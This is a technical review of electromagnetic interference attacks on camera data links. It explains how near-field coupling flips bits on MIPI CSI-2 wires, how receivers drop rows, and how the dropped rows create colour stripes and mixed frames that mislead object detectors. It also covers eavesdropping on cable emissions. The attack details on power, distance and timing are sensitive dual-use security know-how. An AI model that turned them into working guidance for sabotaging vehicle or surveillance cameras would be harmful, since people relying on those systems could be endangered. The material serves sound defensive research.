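# Electromagnetic interference attacks on camera data links and their effect on machine-learning models

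## How a camera delivers an image to a model

An electromagnetic interference attack on a camera data link corrupts an image as it travels from the image sensor to the processor. The attacker uses a transmitter outside the casing to disturb the signals in the short wires between the two chips. Some rows of the image then arrive altered or not at all, although the scene and the software are unchanged. A machine-learning model that processes the image may miss a car or report a person who is not there.

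Owners of phones, webcams and hobbyist boards had been posting photographs crossed by purple bands for about a decade before *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) showed that interference on a camera's data wires produces the same bands, and that an outsider can cause them deliberately in eight commercial cameras. The path of a single frame helps explain why disturbing a few wires can affect an image this much.

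### From light to numbers

An image sensor is a grid of photodiodes, one per pixel. Each builds up charge in proportion to the light that falls on it during the exposure. A photodiode does not distinguish colours, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of tiny colour filters, most often in the Bayer pattern, which repeats a two-by-two block of one red, one blue and two green filters. In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021) attribute the larger share of green to the eye's greater sensitivity to that colour.

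One row of the sensor has alternating blue and green pixels, the next has alternating green and red, and the pattern then repeats. The sensor outputs values without colour labels, so only a value's position in the grid identifies its colour.

Sensors come in two main types. A CCD (charge-coupled device) exposes all its pixels at once, then moves the charge step by step across the chip to a single amplifier and converter. CCDs are now used mainly where picture quality matters most, such as in astronomy and microscopy. In a CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) sensor, each pixel has its own amplifier, and the chip usually exposes and reads its rows one after another. CMOS sensors are cheaper and dominate consumer products, and nearly all research on camera links concerns them.

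During readout, an analogue-to-digital converter turns each pixel's voltage into a whole number, from 0 to 255 with eight bits or from 0 to 1,023 with ten. In poor light, the camera lengthens the exposure until going any longer would slow the frame rate, then amplifies the signal more instead. Exposure and readout can overlap, with one row still collecting light while the converter works on the row before it.

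Many sensors also have optically black pixels, which are ordinary photodiodes under an opaque cover. Ideally they would read zero. But heat frees some charge even in darkness, and the processor uses the resulting small positive readings to correct the black level of the whole picture, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*.

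### The camera link

The numbers now travel to the processor over the camera link, the wires and protocol that carry raw pixel data. The most common protocol is MIPI CSI-2, which dates from 2005. According to the overview in the MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSI-2*, no other embedded camera interface is as widely implemented; the Alliance is the industry body that maintains the standard. Texas Instruments' *MIPI CSI-2 Frame Break Down* (2026) gives the order in which a typical frame crosses the wires:

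1. A frame-start packet of 32 bits opens the picture.
2. One long packet follows for each row. It consists of a 32-bit header with the type of data and the source channel, then the pixel values, then a 16-bit footer.
3. A frame-end packet, again of 32 bits, closes the picture.

Between packets, the wires switch to a low-power state. The header and footer include check codes that the receiver, the hardware at the processor's end, can use to detect corrupted data.

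In one of the *GlitchHiker* tests, a raw image of 640 by 480 pixels took up 384,000 bytes, or ten bits per pixel and 800 bytes per row. CSI-2 sends such an image as 480 long packets of 806 bytes, each carrying one row, plus two short packets of four bytes each. Almost all the data sent is therefore pixel data, and losing a long packet means losing a whole row.

The MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSI 2 Version History Table* (2026) lists frame-start, frame-end and long packets as mandatory in every version from 1.1 (2013) to 4.2 (late 2025). Packets that mark the start and end of a row are optional. If a sensor omits them, the order in which rows arrive determines their positions. Jiang and colleagues found this on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer used repeatedly in these experiments. Its receiver writes each intact row into memory directly after the previous one.

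CSI-2 defines the packets, and a separate electrical layer, often D-PHY, defines the voltages that carry them. D-PHY sends each bit as the voltage difference between two wires (differential signalling), so noise that is equal on both wires cancels out. A typical link has up to four such pairs for data and one for the clock. The maximum rate for a typical link with four data pairs rose from 6 gigabits per second in version 1.1 to 36 in version 4.0.

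Besides CSI-2, the interfaces used inside a camera's casing include the Digital Video Port (DVP), low-voltage differential signalling (LVDS) and the High-speed Serial Pixel Interface (HiSPi). Other links, such as GMSL, USB, Gigabit Ethernet and CoaXPress, connect a complete camera to a computer some distance away. *From MIPI CSI-2 to USB 3.0*, a buyers' guide from the camera maker Basler, lists maximum cable lengths of less than 30 centimetres for CSI-2, 20 metres for GMSL2 and 100 metres for Gigabit Ethernet. Basler rates the CSI-2 cable's robustness to interference and vibration as low and that of all the others as high, but gives no measurements. GMSL can also carry CSI-2 traffic over a longer cable, so a vehicle may contain short stretches of CSI-2 at either end of a GMSL link.

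### From rows to a prediction

Once the rows are in memory, an image signal processor turns the raw picture into one that people and models can use. Its central step is demosaicing, which computes full colour for every pixel from the single colour measured at each. The simplest methods copy or average the neighbours. Jiang and colleagues, in their own simulation, used a better one that also draws on local changes in brightness. At a green pixel in row *i* and column *j*, it estimates the missing red value as

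R̂(i, j) = R̄(i, j) + α · ΔG(i, j)

Here R̄ is the average of the neighbouring red pixels, ΔG is the green value at that spot minus the average of its green neighbours, and α sets the strength of the correction. Edges tend to show up in all colours together, so a jump in green suggests a jump in red.

White balance comes next. A common method, grey-world, assumes that the colours of a scene average to grey. It multiplies every red value by K_g/K_r and every blue value by K_g/K_b, where K_r, K_g and K_b are the averages of the red, green and blue channels. If green averages 100 and red averages 80, every red value increases by a quarter.

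Demosaicing works only if each pixel value is in its correct position in the Bayer pattern. When a row is missing, the processor can treat green values as red or blue, which produces coloured stripes.

After some noise reduction and perhaps compression, the picture reaches a vision model. The model may detect objects and draw labelled boxes around them, segment the picture by outlining objects pixel by pixel, recognise faces or estimate depth. *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) represents the chain as o = C(R(I)), where I is the raw picture, R the reconstruction, C the vision model and o the output. An attack on the link replaces I with a damaged picture I′ but does not change R or C.

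### Intentional interference and other attacks on cameras

Intentional interference is electromagnetic energy that someone sends on purpose to disturb a circuit. Papers on cameras use the terms intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI) and electromagnetic signal injection attacks (ESIA). The interference works because any wire acts to some extent as an antenna.

The attacks considered here are non-invasive, meaning that the attacker does not open the casing, attach wires to the circuit, or gain access to the firmware or software. This excludes earlier work on the same link by Tatsuya Oyama and colleagues, who falsified CSI-2 data through a physical connection to the lines.

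Köhler and colleagues distinguish attacks that enter through the sensing part, using the physical quantity it is built to measure, from attacks that act on a later component. Lasers and bright lamps belong to the first group. They need a line of sight to the lens, and a suddenly overexposed frame is easy to notice. A strong laser can also damage the sensor permanently. In *Visible-Band Nanosecond Pulsed Laser Damage Thresholds of Silicon 2D Imaging Arrays*, Westgate and James (2022) fired green nanosecond pulses at CCD and CMOS sensors and found that both had a 95 per cent probability of damage at roughly 0.08 joules per square centimetre. Radio interference on the data link belongs to the second group and can pass through a plastic housing from the side or from behind. In laboratory tests by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, the images showed no ill effects when the transmitter was off.

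Ultrasound attacks exploit the camera's image-stabilisation mechanism to blur the image. A printed patch or sticker changes the object in front of the lens, and the camera records it accurately. Electromagnetic pulses can also disrupt a processor directly, causing it to skip or garble a step of its calculation even if the input is correct. An attack on the camera link instead feeds a wrong input to a processor that is working correctly, so defences against processor attacks may not help against link attacks, or vice versa.

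### What the attacker knows and can reach

Most studies make similar assumptions about the attacker. The attacker knows which camera model the target uses and can buy or borrow one to practise on. The attacker can get close to the target briefly, for instance while a vehicle or surveillance camera is unattended, but has no time to take it apart. Commercial radio equipment is enough to carry out the attack. During the attack, the attacker cannot see the target camera's images.

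"Close" means very close. The longest reach that Jiang and colleagues report is a little over 30 centimetres, with a directional antenna.

An attacker who cannot see the camera's output may still know which part of the frame is being transmitted. Köhler and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the output, and infer that the attacker cannot synchronise with the sensor's readout, so an injected pattern lands at an unpredictable place in the frame. Jiang and colleagues accept the same restriction, but they time their interference using the link's own faint emissions, from which they can tell when a frame begins.

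An attacker cannot easily make the model commit a particular mistake, so most experiments are untargeted, and any hidden, invented or mislabelled object counts as a success. To make one chosen truck disappear, the attacker must know the scene as the camera records it and work out how to corrupt the image to suit that scene, almost instantly if the scene is moving.

### How researchers score the damage

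To score a detector, an evaluator must first decide whether a predicted box matches a real object. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If one 100-by-100-pixel box sits 25 pixels to the side of another, they share 7,500 of the 12,500 pixels they cover, for an IoU of 0.6. At 50 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.33. Many studies require an IoU of at least 0.5, so only the first pair would count as a match.

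Precision and recall follow from the matches:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of objects missed. If a street has ten cars and a detector marks eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6. Either figure can mislead on its own. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of the widely used YOLO detector. Under attack, its precision rose from 0.736 to 0.810, while its recall fell from 0.750 to 0.555. It reported fewer objects and was right about more of them, but it also missed more objects, which is dangerous when one of them is a pedestrian.

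Mean average precision (mAP) combines precision and recall. For each class, the evaluator ranks the detections by the model's confidence, accepts them one at a time from the top, and records precision as recall grows. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is the average precision for that class, and mAP is the mean over all classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. A suffix gives the IoU threshold. mAP50 uses 0.5, mAP75 uses 0.75, and mAP50:95 averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Papers report losses in mAP either as a difference or as a percentage of the starting value, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 may be reported as 0.15 or as 25 per cent.

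Attack success rate is the share of attacked images in which the model's output changes in a way the study counts as success. Jiang and colleagues count an attack on an image as successful if at least one object changes. They call an object hidden if its box disappears, created if a box appears where there was none, and altered if a box in the same place (IoU above 0.5) has a new label. One image can show all three changes, so their separate rates add up to more than the overall success rate.

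This is a generous measure, because losing one distant car in a crowded street counts as a full success even though it would barely change mAP. mAP also compares the model's output with labels that people have checked, whereas the success rate in *GlitchHiker* compares it with the model's own output before the attack. Two undisturbed photographs of the same scene can yield slightly different boxes, so interpreting a success rate requires knowing how often the output changes when nobody is transmitting. The *GlitchHiker* results tables don't give this figure, so its high success rates may partly reflect changes that the attack didn't cause.

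## How an outside field changes the bits on the wires

An iPhone 5 owner reported pink stripes in photographs in 2012, and over the next eight years users of the Google Pixel, the Raspberry Pi camera, and Dell and HP webcams reported similar pink or purple bands. Stray light did not explain them, and some owners suspected electromagnetic interference from the surroundings or from another part of the device. To test this, Jiang and colleagues used an electrostatic gun, which imitates static discharges, on the cable between a camera module and a Raspberry Pi. The camera then produced purple bands and frames that mixed two moments of the scene. A steady radio signal from a small magnetic probe had the same effect. The experiment does not prove that interference caused every earlier complaint, because a loose connector can also corrupt data.

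To find where the energy entered, they used a 30-centimetre cable and held the probe at three places in turn, one of them over the cable, shielding the other two each time. Faults appeared only when the probe was over the cable. They tested only one camera module, and the cable was about twice the usual length, which made this result more likely. A stronger field might still disturb the sensor or the processor directly.

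### How a cable picks up a field

Coupling is the transfer of energy from an outside field into a conductor. An alternating field pushes the electrons in a wire back and forth. The resulting voltage adds to the voltage the wire already carries, so the circuit at the far end receives only the sum of the two.

The wavelength determines which kind of coupling matters. It equals the speed of light divided by the frequency, so at 85 megahertz (MHz), a frequency typical of the laboratory work, it is about 3.5 metres. A 16-centimetre ribbon cable is less than a twentieth of that, so it is electrically short, meaning shorter than about a tenth of a wavelength. The voltage along such a cable rises and falls nearly in step, and the cable is a poor antenna for distant transmitters.

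Close to a transmitter, however, coupling does not depend on radio waves in the usual sense. Around a small antenna, the near field extends to roughly the wavelength divided by 2π, which is 0.56 metres at 85 MHz. Much of the energy there moves back and forth between the antenna and its surroundings instead of travelling away. The electric and magnetic parts of the field can act on a nearby cable almost independently. The electric part drives current through the small stray capacitance between the antenna and the wires. The magnetic part induces a voltage around any loop that it passes through:

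V = 2πf · A · B · cos θ

Here f is the frequency, A the area of the loop, B the peak strength of the magnetic field, and θ the angle between the field and a line perpendicular to the loop. Two neighbouring wires in a ribbon cable, 16 centimetres long and half a millimetre apart, enclose 80 square millimetres. At 85 MHz, a field of one microtesla, about a fiftieth of the Earth's steady field, induces up to 43 millivolts (mV) around that loop. The cable as a whole also forms a loop with the metal of the circuit board. If the gap between them is 5 millimetres, that loop has ten times the area and picks up 430 mV.

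Far from an antenna, a radio wave with a magnetic field of one microtesla has an electric field of 300 volts per metre, vastly more than ordinary radio reception involves. An attacker can produce such a field with modest power only at close range.

The near field also weakens faster with distance than the far field. For a small antenna, its strongest components fall with the cube of the distance, so moving from 5 to 20 centimetres reduces them 64-fold, compared with fourfold in the far field. In their study of optically black pixels, Zhang and colleagues measured how the disturbance declined over the same distances and attributed the decline to the inverse-square law. That law describes power in the far field, but at every frequency they used, the near field of a small antenna would extend beyond 45 centimetres. The cube law is also only approximate here, because a real antenna is not small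 compared with a gap of 5 centimetres. Extrapolating from these measurements with either law would therefore not give a reliable estimate of the power needed for an attack from across a room.

### Power, orientation, length and resonance

The same experiments varied power, antenna angle and cable length, and measured the effect by the spread of values in covered pixels, which indirectly reflects what happened on the wires. The spread generally grew with power, and below 2 watts the colour stripes were barely noticeable. Induced voltage grows with the square root of transmitted power, so doubling the voltage takes four times the power.

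Orientation had a less regular effect. The disturbance was strong with the antenna at 0 and 90 degrees to the cable and weakest at 60 degrees. In a single flat loop, the disturbance would follow the cosine in the formula and change steadily between 0 and 90 degrees, so energy probably entered by more than one route.

Cable length also had no simple effect on the disturbance. Among cables from 16 to 100 centimetres long, the disturbance was largest at 30 and 75 centimetres and smallest at 100. An antenna 5 centimetres away acts mainly on the nearest part of the cable, so extra length elsewhere does not necessarily add much disturbance, but it does change the frequencies at which the cable resonates.

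Resonance occurs because a conductor stores energy in both its magnetic and its electric field. If the inductance is L and the capacitance C, energy passes between the two most readily at

f₀ = 1 / (2π√(LC))

Interference at that frequency adds a little energy in each cycle, and the voltage builds up until energy is lost as fast as it is added. An isolated straight wire first resonates when it is about half a wavelength long, which for a 16-centimetre wire means just under 1 gigahertz. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless saw stripes at every frequency they tried, all of which were at most a ninth of that. The cable's connections to the board and its power lead may create lower resonances, or the near field may be strong enough to cause the stripes without resonance.

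Other evidence also suggests that resonance lowers the power an attacker needs but is not essential. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency steps in their tests were too coarse to find any camera's resonance, yet all eight cameras failed. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) reports an effect on a closed commercial device at a single frequency that the researchers had not optimised.

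### The cable as a transmitter

A conductor that picks up a given frequency well also radiates it well, so a camera cable should leak the data it carries. In *EM Eye*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2024) held a small probe near each part of a Raspberry Pi camera while shielding the rest, and received by far the clearest signal at the cable. The link sends pixels in a fixed order, so they could convert signal strength into brightness, row by row, to obtain a grey picture of the scene. A neural network trained on pairs of true and reconstructed images then removed much of the distortion. Such a network can add plausible but false detail, but the untreated pictures already showed the main outlines.

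Here longer cables almost always gave better pictures. The greatest usable distance rose from 50 centimetres with a 3-centimetre cable to 4.5 metres with a 50-centimetre one. Wrapping the cable in aluminium foil weakened the emission by about 14 decibels but did not hide the picture. All 12 commercial devices in the study leaked recognisable images, over distances from 1 centimetre for one phone to 5 metres for a home camera. Long and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the phones' shorter, better-shielded cables.

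Four of these devices were also among the eight cameras that Jiang and colleagues attacked. Eavesdropping worked on the four from between 30 centimetres and 5 metres away, while the attack worked from 7.5 centimetres at most. The attacker has to be closer because the attack must produce a voltage in the cable comparable to the link's own, whereas an eavesdropper can amplify a faint signal and average it over many frames.

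### How much voltage flips a bit

Engineers describe the voltages on a pair of wires, D+ and D−, by their difference and their average:

v_dm = D+ − D−

v_cm = (D+ + D−) / 2

The difference between the voltages on the two wires, called the differential mode, carries the data. Their average is the common mode. Suppose D+ is at 300 mV and D− is at 100 mV, so the difference and the average are both 200 mV. Noise that adds 50 mV to both wires is common-mode noise, which raises the average to 250 mV but leaves the difference at 200 mV. If the noise instead adds 20 mV to D+ and 50 mV to D−, the difference falls to 170 mV. This 30 mV change is differential-mode noise, which the receiver cannot distinguish from the signal.

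This example uses the nominal voltages for D-PHY. Texas Instruments' *SN65DPHY440SS, SN75DPHY440SS* (2016), the datasheet for a chip that receives and retransmits D-PHY signals, gives a typical difference of 200 mV at the transmitter and a threshold of 70 mV at the receiver. An Intel design note (2019) gives the same threshold. The receiver must read a difference above +70 mV as one bit value and a difference below −70 mV as the other, but the specification doesn't guarantee either reading for differences in between.

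Noise that reduces a 200 mV difference by 130 mV therefore brings the bit to the edge of the uncertain zone, and a reduction of 270 mV guarantees a wrong bit. Real receivers usually switch near zero, so a reduction of about 200 mV would typically be enough to flip the bit. The margin is smaller with a weak transmitter and slightly different for chips with another threshold. For example, Efinix's *T85 MIPI Electrical Specifications and Timing* lists a threshold of 40 mV for a programmable chip.

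| Difference sent | Receiver threshold | Noise that makes the bit uncertain | Noise that guarantees a wrong bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mV (typical) | 70 mV | 130 mV | 270 mV |
| 140 mV (lowest permitted) | 70 mV | 70 mV | 210 mV |
| 200 mV (typical) | 40 mV | 160 mV | 240 mV |

Losses along the cable shrink the margin further. To flip a bit, the noise must also oppose it when the receiver samples it. Half a cycle at 85 MHz lasts about 6 nanoseconds, during which a pair running at one gigabit per second carries six bits. The noise can turn ones into zeros during one half-cycle and zeros into ones during the next. Bits that already have the value the noise pushes toward arrive intact.

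### Why the noise does not fully cancel

Differential signalling, the usual reason for thinking the link safe, cancels outside noise completely only if both wires pick up the same voltage, the two sides of the circuit are perfectly balanced, and the receiver stays within its input range.

Two neighbouring wires pick up nearly equal interference from a distant source, but the difference grows as the source gets closer. If the field falls with the cube of the distance and the wires are half a millimetre apart, the field from a source 5 centimetres away is about 3 per cent stronger at the nearer wire. At 5 metres, the difference is below 0.1 per cent. In a twisted pair, each wire is the nearer one in turn, but the wires in a flat ribbon cable run side by side along its whole length, so the small differences add up.

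Even when both wires pick up the same interference, an unbalanced circuit converts part of it into a voltage difference between them. *PowerRadio* (2024), a study of interference that enters sensors through their power and ground wiring, derives that the impedances of the two lines, and their stray impedances to the surroundings, must match exactly to avoid this. Practical circuits rarely achieve that. Efinix's table allows the two output impedances of a D-PHY transmitter, nominally 50 ohms each, to differ by 20 per cent. If they are 45 and 55 ohms, with the usual 100-ohm resistor between the wires at the receiver, and interference drives the same current into both wires, about a tenth of the common-mode voltage becomes a difference between them.

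The leakage in *EM Eye* may also be a sign of imbalance between the wires. Equal and opposite currents in two adjacent wires produce fields that nearly cancel a short distance away, so a perfectly balanced pair would be hard to eavesdrop on from several metres. But this evidence is indirect, because a transmitter can add a small common-mode signal that changes with the data and would radiate even from a well-balanced cable.

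A receiver's input range may be the tightest limit. According to Texas Instruments, the steady common-mode voltage must stay between 70 and 330 mV, which leaves 130 mV on either side of the nominal 200 mV. In the unbalanced circuit above, a common-mode shift of 130 mV would create a difference of only 13 mV, a tenth of what makes a typical bit uncertain. The receiver would leave its specified range long before that imbalance alone could cause an error. The limits for alternating noise are stricter. Efinix lists 25 mV for common-mode interference between 50 and 450 MHz, and 50 mV above 450 MHz. A receiver may still work beyond these limits, since manufacturers leave some margin, but it is no longer guaranteed to.

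What can happen beyond the limits is the subject of Zhang and Rasmussen (2022), in *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Differential Signaling*. They assume that both wires pick up exactly the same signal, and describe the output o of the circuit that subtracts one wire from the other as

o = G_dm · v_dm + G_cm · v_cm + F(v_dm, v_cm) + n

G_dm and G_cm are the amplification of the differential and common modes, F is distortion from components whose output is not proportional to their input, and n is random noise. In normal operation, G_cm is tiny. A typical circuit suppresses the common mode by at least 70 decibels, which reduces one volt to about a third of a millivolt. Above the circuit's working frequency range, both G_cm and F grow.

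Researchers fed the same signal into both inputs of five widely used chips and measured the output. One chip's output stayed at its background level of 0.06 volts up to 1 MHz, then climbed once the frequency passed 10 MHz. The other four also let the signal through at high frequencies.

That signal can change a bit even when it oscillates too fast for the next circuit to follow. Protective components clip one side of the wave, and the input stage charges and discharges at unequal rates, so the voltage shifts in one direction and stays there. Zhang and Rasmussen used this method to inject bits with success rates of up to 90 per cent and to send a false message wirelessly into a CAN bus, the network that connects control units in cars.

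The tested chips serve CAN and RS-485, an industrial data link, and are far slower than D-PHY. A frequency well above a CAN chip's working range may fall within that of a D-PHY receiver, which could reject the interference much better. The mechanism may also apply to cameras, but the measured voltages and success rates do not.

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect directly with an oscilloscope, recording both data wires while the Raspberry Pi camera sent one image row under strong interference. They then subtracted one trace from the other. The wires had picked up different amounts of noise, and some of it remained in the difference. The board's firmware log also filled with transmission errors when the faults appeared. The trace cannot separate the effects of unequal pick-up and imbalance. The oscilloscope's leads may also have collected noise, but the log supports the result independently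 of them.

Differential signalling also covers only part of the traffic. In the low-power state between packets, a D-PHY receiver compares each wire with ground, so common-mode noise does not cancel. The voltage margins are wider, however. By Texas Instruments' figures, a high wire is at about 1.2 volts and must stay above 0.88, and a low wire must stay below 0.55. Receivers may also ignore pulses shorter than 20 nanoseconds, which would filter out much of the interference at 85 MHz. If enough noise still gets through, the receiver can miss the sequence that announces a packet and lose the packet, even though every data bit in it was correct. *GlitchHiker* does not distinguish such losses from wrong data bits.

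A small fraction of wrong bits can damage many rows. The 806-byte packets in the *GlitchHiker* test contain 6,448 bits each. If one bit in 10,000 is wrong and the errors are independent, a packet has about a 52 per cent chance of arriving intact (0.9999 to the power of 6,448). At one in 1,000, the chance is below 0.2 per cent. Real errors cluster while the transmitter is on, so at the same error rate they would damage fewer packets but leave more wrong bits in each. The Raspberry Pi's receiver discards a row whose errors it cannot correct.

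## How lost rows turn into coloured stripes and mixed frames

A 640-by-480 raw frame from the Raspberry Pi camera contains about three million bits of pixel data. A single wrong bit near the top can miscolour almost the entire picture because of how the receiver handles the row that contains it.

### How the receiver closes the gap

The receiver writes incoming rows into a buffer, an area of memory reserved for one frame. Its write pointer holds the address for the next row. After an intact row, the pointer moves forward by the length of one row, here 800 bytes. After a row with errors that the receiver cannot correct, the pointer does not move, so the next intact row overwrites the damaged one. If interference damages row 100, row 101 takes its place and every later row also moves up by one, leaving no blank line where the missing row was.

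Jiang and colleagues worked this out partly from the source code of the driver, the software that controls the receiver. According to the code, the hardware checks each packet and reports errors through a status register. The errors in the firmware log fit this, and the Raspberry Pi engineers who write the driver confirmed that the chip discards the affected rows.

The researchers also found that one raw frame captured during an attack took up 380,928 bytes instead of the usual 384,000. They took this as a sign of missing rows, but the difference of 3,072 bytes equals 3.84 rows, so it can't be the number of missing rows multiplied by the row size. The smaller size is exactly 93 times 4,096 bytes, a common block size in computer storage, so the file may just end at a block boundary. The code and the engineers' confirmation are much better evidence of missing rows.

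Dave Stevenson's *BCM283x / BCM271x Unicam Capture Driver*, the version of this software in the Linux kernel, gives later stages no warning of lost rows. It calculates how many rows have arrived from how far the write pointer has moved, so it counts 477 rows in a frame that has lost three, but it uses that number only in a debugging message. When the frame ends, the driver marks the buffer as complete and passes it on at full size, without an error flag. The accompanying register list, *bcm2835 unicam regs*, includes a status bit named CRCE, presumably for checksum errors, but the driver's frame-end routine does not act on it. With this version of the driver, a raw file should never be short, though the version that Jiang and colleagues used may have behaved differently.

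It is less certain how many other cameras work this way. *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) states that an earlier study verified the behaviour in many commercial products. In *GlitchHiker*, all eight cameras produced stripes and mixed frames, but the researchers examined the receiver's behaviour only on the Raspberry Pi. The similar pictures from the other seven are fairly good evidence that they work the same way, since few other faults would recolour whole blocks of rows between sharp horizontal edges.

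### One lost row in a Bayer grid

A small example shows how a missing row changes the colours. Suppose a sensor has eight rows of four pixels, numbered from 0. Even rows have blue and green filters, and odd rows have green and red. The camera photographs a plain grey card, and the blue pixels read 80, the green 100 and the red 50. Interference damages rows 1 and 4, and the receiver discards them.

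| Place in memory | Row stored there | Values | Colours the processor assigns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80, 100, 80, 100 | B, G, B, G | correct |
| 1 | 2 | 80, 100, 80, 100 | G, R, G, R | wrong |
| 2 | 3 | 100, 50, 100, 50 | B, G, B, G | wrong |
| 3 | 5 | 100, 50, 100, 50 | G, R, G, R | correct |
| 4 | 6 | 80, 100, 80, 100 | B, G, B, G | correct |
| 5 | 7 | 100, 50, 100, 50 | G, R, G, R | correct |
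| 6 | 6, from an earlier frame | 80, 100, 80, 100 | B, G, B, G | correct |
| 7 | 7, from an earlier frame | 100, 50, 100, 50 | G, R, G, R | correct |

Place 1 should hold a green-and-red row, but it now holds row 2, which is blue and green. The processor assigns colours by position, so it treats the blue readings of 80 as green and the green readings of 100 as red. In place 2, which now holds row 3, it treats green readings as blue and red readings as green. The loss of row 4 moves every row below it up one more place. Row 5 therefore lands in place 3, which has the same filter pattern as place 5, and the colours are correct again.

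The Bayer pattern repeats every two rows, so a row has the wrong colours if it has moved by an odd number of places. Losing an odd number of consecutive rows to interference therefore starts a colour stripe, or ends one that has already begun, while losing an even number has neither effect.

Losing an even number of rows still damages the picture, but less visibly. If a burst of interference destroys ten consecutive rows in the middle of a car, the car becomes ten rows shorter and everything below it moves up, but the colours do not change. Interference may therefore leave a coloured stripe in one frame and none in the next, depending on whether it destroys an odd or even number of rows.

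### Why the stripe is usually purple

Inside a stripe, each red or blue position holds a green reading, and the green positions hold blue readings in one row and red readings in the next. After demosaicing, the new colour values in an evenly coloured area are roughly

R′ = G

B′ = G

G′ = (R + B) / 2

Red and blue are now equal, so before white balance each colour in the stripe is a shade of purple if the original green value was higher than the average of the original red and blue, green if it was lower, and grey if they were equal.

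Jiang and colleagues showed this on a standard colour chart. The green patch turned purple and the red one turned green, while the six patches from white to black did not change. They explain that exchanging the colour channels does not affect a grey, which has equal values in all three.

They also explain the usual purple by noting that green readings tend to be higher than red and blue ones. Green more likely reads higher because typical sensors respond more strongly through the green filter in ordinary light, which is why white balance usually has to amplify red and blue. They attribute the difference to the layout of the filters, but having twice as many green pixels does not make each one read higher.

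This also means that many greys change colour inside a stripe on a real sensor. To make the grey card in the example look grey, white balance doubles the red values and multiplies the blue ones by 1.25, which brings all three channels to 100. Inside the stripe, the raw values are 100 for red, 65 for green and 100 for blue. The same correction turns them into 200, 65 and 125, a strong pinkish purple. One would expect the unchanged greys on the chart if the exchanged colours were already balanced, or if the sensor's three channels responded almost equally. Very dark areas keep their colour on any sensor because all their raw values are close to zero, and badly overexposed areas do so because all their values are at the maximum.

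White balance can also spread the error to undamaged rows. Suppose the grey card fills the frame, a stripe covers half of it, and the processor applies the grey-world method to the damaged frame. The average raw values are then 75 for red, 82.5 for green and 90 for blue, so the processor multiplies red by 1.1 and blue by about 0.92. The stripe comes out purple (110, 65, 92) and the undamaged half comes out distinctly green (55, 100, 73). Cameras that adjust white balance over many frames would show less of this effect in a brief attack.

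### Where the stripes fall

In the 2026 version of their simulation framework, Zhang and colleagues give a rule for calculating the edges of each stripe from the lost rows. If the lost rows, in order from the top, are x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the edges lie at

x′ᵢ = xᵢ − 2 · ⌊(i + 1) / 2⌋

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Even values of i give the first row of a stripe, and odd values give the last. In the grey-card example, x₀ is 1 and x₁ is 4. The stripe starts at row 1 and ends at row 4 − 2 = 2, so rows 1 and 2 have the wrong colours, as in the table.

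The subtraction is necessary because each earlier loss moves the rows below it up by one. If the receiver discards rows 100, 161, 300 and 341, the first stripe covers rows 100 to 159 (60 rows), and the second covers rows 298 to 337 (40 rows). The height of a stripe is the number of rows that arrived intact between the two losses. If two adjacent rows are lost, no rows arrive between them and the stripe has height zero, so losing an even number of adjacent rows has no effect on colour.

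If the number of separate losses is odd, the last stripe continues to the bottom of the frame, or close to it, because no later loss ends it. A single loss at a random height therefore miscolours half the picture on average. Two random losses miscolour an average of a third, and ten about 45 per cent. Further losses mostly divide the picture into more, thinner stripes without miscolouring much more of it.

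The sensor sends rows from top to bottom, so a stripe's position also depends on when the interference occurs. Jiang and colleagues moved a stripe down by delaying the interference within the frame, and widened it by leaving more time between two bursts. They produced images with one to nine stripes in this way, which would be hard to explain if the fault were in the lens or in later processing.

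Zhang and colleagues tested the row-drop explanation more closely. They located the stripes in real attacked images, used the rule to infer which rows were missing, and removed the same rows from an undisturbed image of the scene. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the result scored about 0.9 against the real attacked image, about the same as two undisturbed images compared with each other. Removing random rows gave only about 0.5. Some of this agreement is expected, because the researchers inferred the missing rows from the same attacked images. Even so, removing rows could hardly match those images so well if row drops were not the main cause. The test covered four sensor models, but only with a Raspberry Pi as the receiver.

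Row drops also move and shrink objects. An object moves up by the number of rows lost above it and becomes shorter by the number lost within it. If an object occupies rows 200 to 299, and the receiver discards four rows above it and two inside it, the object ends up in rows 196 to 293. Boxes around the old and new positions would still have an IoU of about 0.90. A few lost rows therefore usually shift an object too little to affect how a detector is scored, and the colours and edges of the stripes cause more serious damage.

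### Rows from another frame

The attacked pictures in *GlitchHiker* always have their full height, even though rows are lost, because the receiver does not clear the buffer before reusing it. If 40 of 480 rows are missing when the frame-end packet arrives, the new frame fills only the first 440 rows of the buffer, and the last 40 still contain rows from an earlier frame. The image processor treats the whole buffer as one picture.

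In a motionless scene, this only repeats the bottom of the picture. The last 40 rows of the new frame appear 40 rows too high, with the old copies below them. In a moving scene, the rows above and below the join show different moments. At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves almost half a metre between frames. The stale rows can be more than one frame old, because Stevenson's driver takes buffers from a queue. With four buffers in rotation, the stale rows would be four frames old, and the car would have moved almost two metres.

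These stale rows are in their original places, so their colours are normal if the earlier frame was intact. After an odd number of losses, the last stripe should therefore end just above them. In their simulation, Zhang and colleagues instead assume that rows from the next frame move up to fill the gap, and they imitate this by copying rows from the top of the image to the bottom. The two versions give almost the same picture when only a few rows are missing.

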